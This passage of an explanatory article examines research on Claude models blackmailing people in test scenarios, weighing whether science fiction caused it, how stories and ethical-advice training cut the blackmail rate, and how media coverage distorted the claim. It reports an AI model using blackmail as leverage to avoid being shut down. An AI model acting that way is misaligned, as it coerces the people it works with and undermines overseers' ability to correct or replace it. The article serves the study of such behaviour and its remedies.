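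With a larger collection that combined documents about the constitution with stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. This is the strongest evidence that stories help, but it doesn't separate their effect from that of the documents. Their effect is clearer in another comparison, in which the researchers added about 12,000 stories to the other documents. Misbehaviour fell to between a third and three-quarters of its level with the documents alone. Many of these stories only show an AI staying calm in a difficult conversation, while the narrator explains what the AI is thinking and why.

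Fiction helped Claude but did little for the small models trained on text about Huckleberry Finn. The reasons narrated in Claude's training stories may explain the difference, or the larger model may have been better at applying what it learned. The tests also differed, so the cause is hard to identify.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail. Haiku 4.5's score means less than it seems to, because Anthropic had trained that model on situations much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 had the same training and almost stopped blackmailing people, but it misbehaved more than later models in situations unlike those in its training. Anthropic (2026) has since described other harmful behaviour found in simulations with models from several developers.

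### Did science fiction cause the blackmail?

Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs through science fiction. The guess is reasonable, since science fiction is full of AIs that resist being switched off, but the researchers didn't test it. They never trained a Claude model without science fiction to see whether it still blackmailed people.

The success of training on better stories doesn't prove that stories about hostile AI caused Claude's misbehaviour, because a remedy can work without being related to the cause. Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice worked at least as well, though these contained no stories about AIs in trouble. Just 3 million tokens of them cut the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. That result doesn't show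 that Claude had turned to blackmail because its training data contained too little advice of this kind.

By comparison, training Claude on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in situations like the test reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Claude seems to have lacked practice in explaining why blackmail is wrong, which is a fault in its training regardless of the text it was trained on earlier.

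Science fiction about computers is also an odd place to learn blackmail. HAL kills his crew, Skynet launches missiles and AM tortures people, but none of them threatens to expose an affair. People in thrillers and newspapers often do. Claude may have learned from science fiction that an AI fights to stay switched on, and may have learned to use blackmail from stories about people.

Tice and colleagues removed text and retrained, which is the right kind of test, but they removed far too much to answer this question. Their filter deleted any document that mentioned one of 32 fictional machines, such as HAL 9000 or Skynet, named an AI company or AI safety organisation, or contained one of 151 general terms, including "LLM" and "transformer". Because "transformer" is also an electrical term, the filter presumably deleted some articles about electricity. It also deleted any document that mentioned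 a robot and contained a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". Technical terms like "machine learning" were among the most common reasons for deletion. One of the deleted documents is a news report about a public meeting on military ethics at Carnegie Mellon University.

The improvement from 45 to 31 per cent could therefore come from removing the fiction, the research, the news, or all of them together. To find out, someone could train one model without fiction about AI, another without research and news about AI, and a third without a similar amount of unrelated text. Training all three would cost about $105,000 at the price Tice and colleagues paid. Sorting the text would be the hardest part, because a model probably learns more about HAL from thousands of reviews, jokes and newspaper columns that mention him than from Clarke's novel.

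For now, the best-supported account is that Claude learned from some mixture of texts that AIs protect themselves, and that Anthropic's safety training didn't teach it otherwise for situations like these. Anthropic could fix the safety training without knowing exactly which texts Claude had learned this from.

### How the claim spread

On X, Anthropic attributed Claude's blackmail attempts to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Such text includes news, research and forum posts as well as fiction. Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* quotes Anthropic's sentence but introduces it as a claim about fictional stories. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) also specifies fiction, although the article quotes the qualifier "most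 likely".

Space Daily's *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026) goes furthest in blaming fiction. It says the company concluded that these systems "have read too much science fiction", and lists HAL, Skynet and AM among the causes. The passages that later circulated online don't mention the gaps in safety training that the researchers considered largely responsible for the behavior.

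The Next Web (2026) also blurred the remedy, reporting that Anthropic wrote stories in which fictional AIs face the same kind of trap and choose differently. The researchers kept training on situations like the test separate from training on stories unrelated to it. The distinction matters because a model that behaves well after training on unrelated stories has learned something more general than how to pass the test.

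Some critics thought Anthropic was making excuses. Vermes, in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, asks why the company doesn't take responsibility instead of blaming everything people have written. This criticism is only partly fair, because in the X post she quotes, Anthropic also admitted that its own later training "wasn't making it better", and its researchers devoted most of their technical account to improving that training.

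Elon Musk applied the claim to people who warn about AI. *‘Maybe me too’* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts that Musk asked, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would threaten humanity. Musk added that he might be to blame as well. He was probably joking, but the evidence that such warnings affect models is about as good as the evidence that fiction does. Tice and colleagues' filter removed writing about AI safety along with the fiction, and nobody has tested the two separately.

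But their results give people like Yudkowsky little reason to stop writing. Adding good examples to unfiltered text worked far better than removing everything about AI. When the researchers did both, the filter made hardly any further difference after assistant training.

Both sides of the argument over whether AI risk is just science fiction have also used the tests. When the first results came out in 2025, Peter Salib wrote in a legal commentary that worries about rogue AI had until then mostly belonged to science fiction, and he presented the tests as evidence that this was changing. In 2026, Space Daily used the same tests to argue that the model was following a genre and had no malice. Like Melanie Mitchell, The Next Web argued that an AI can do harm even if it is only playing a role.

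If Claude did mistake the test for a story, the design of the test may have encouraged it, because a scenario vivid enough to impress policymakers is also likely to resemble a thriller. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), says the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people".

The scenario has itself since become a story about hostile AI. Kutasov and colleagues chose models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail results, so that their pretraining data could not include accounts of the test. Newer models may well have been trained on such accounts. In August 2026, someone reposted Space Daily's article on Free Republic, an American political forum, and filed it under "sorrydave", after HAL's apology to Bowman for not letting him back into the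 ship.
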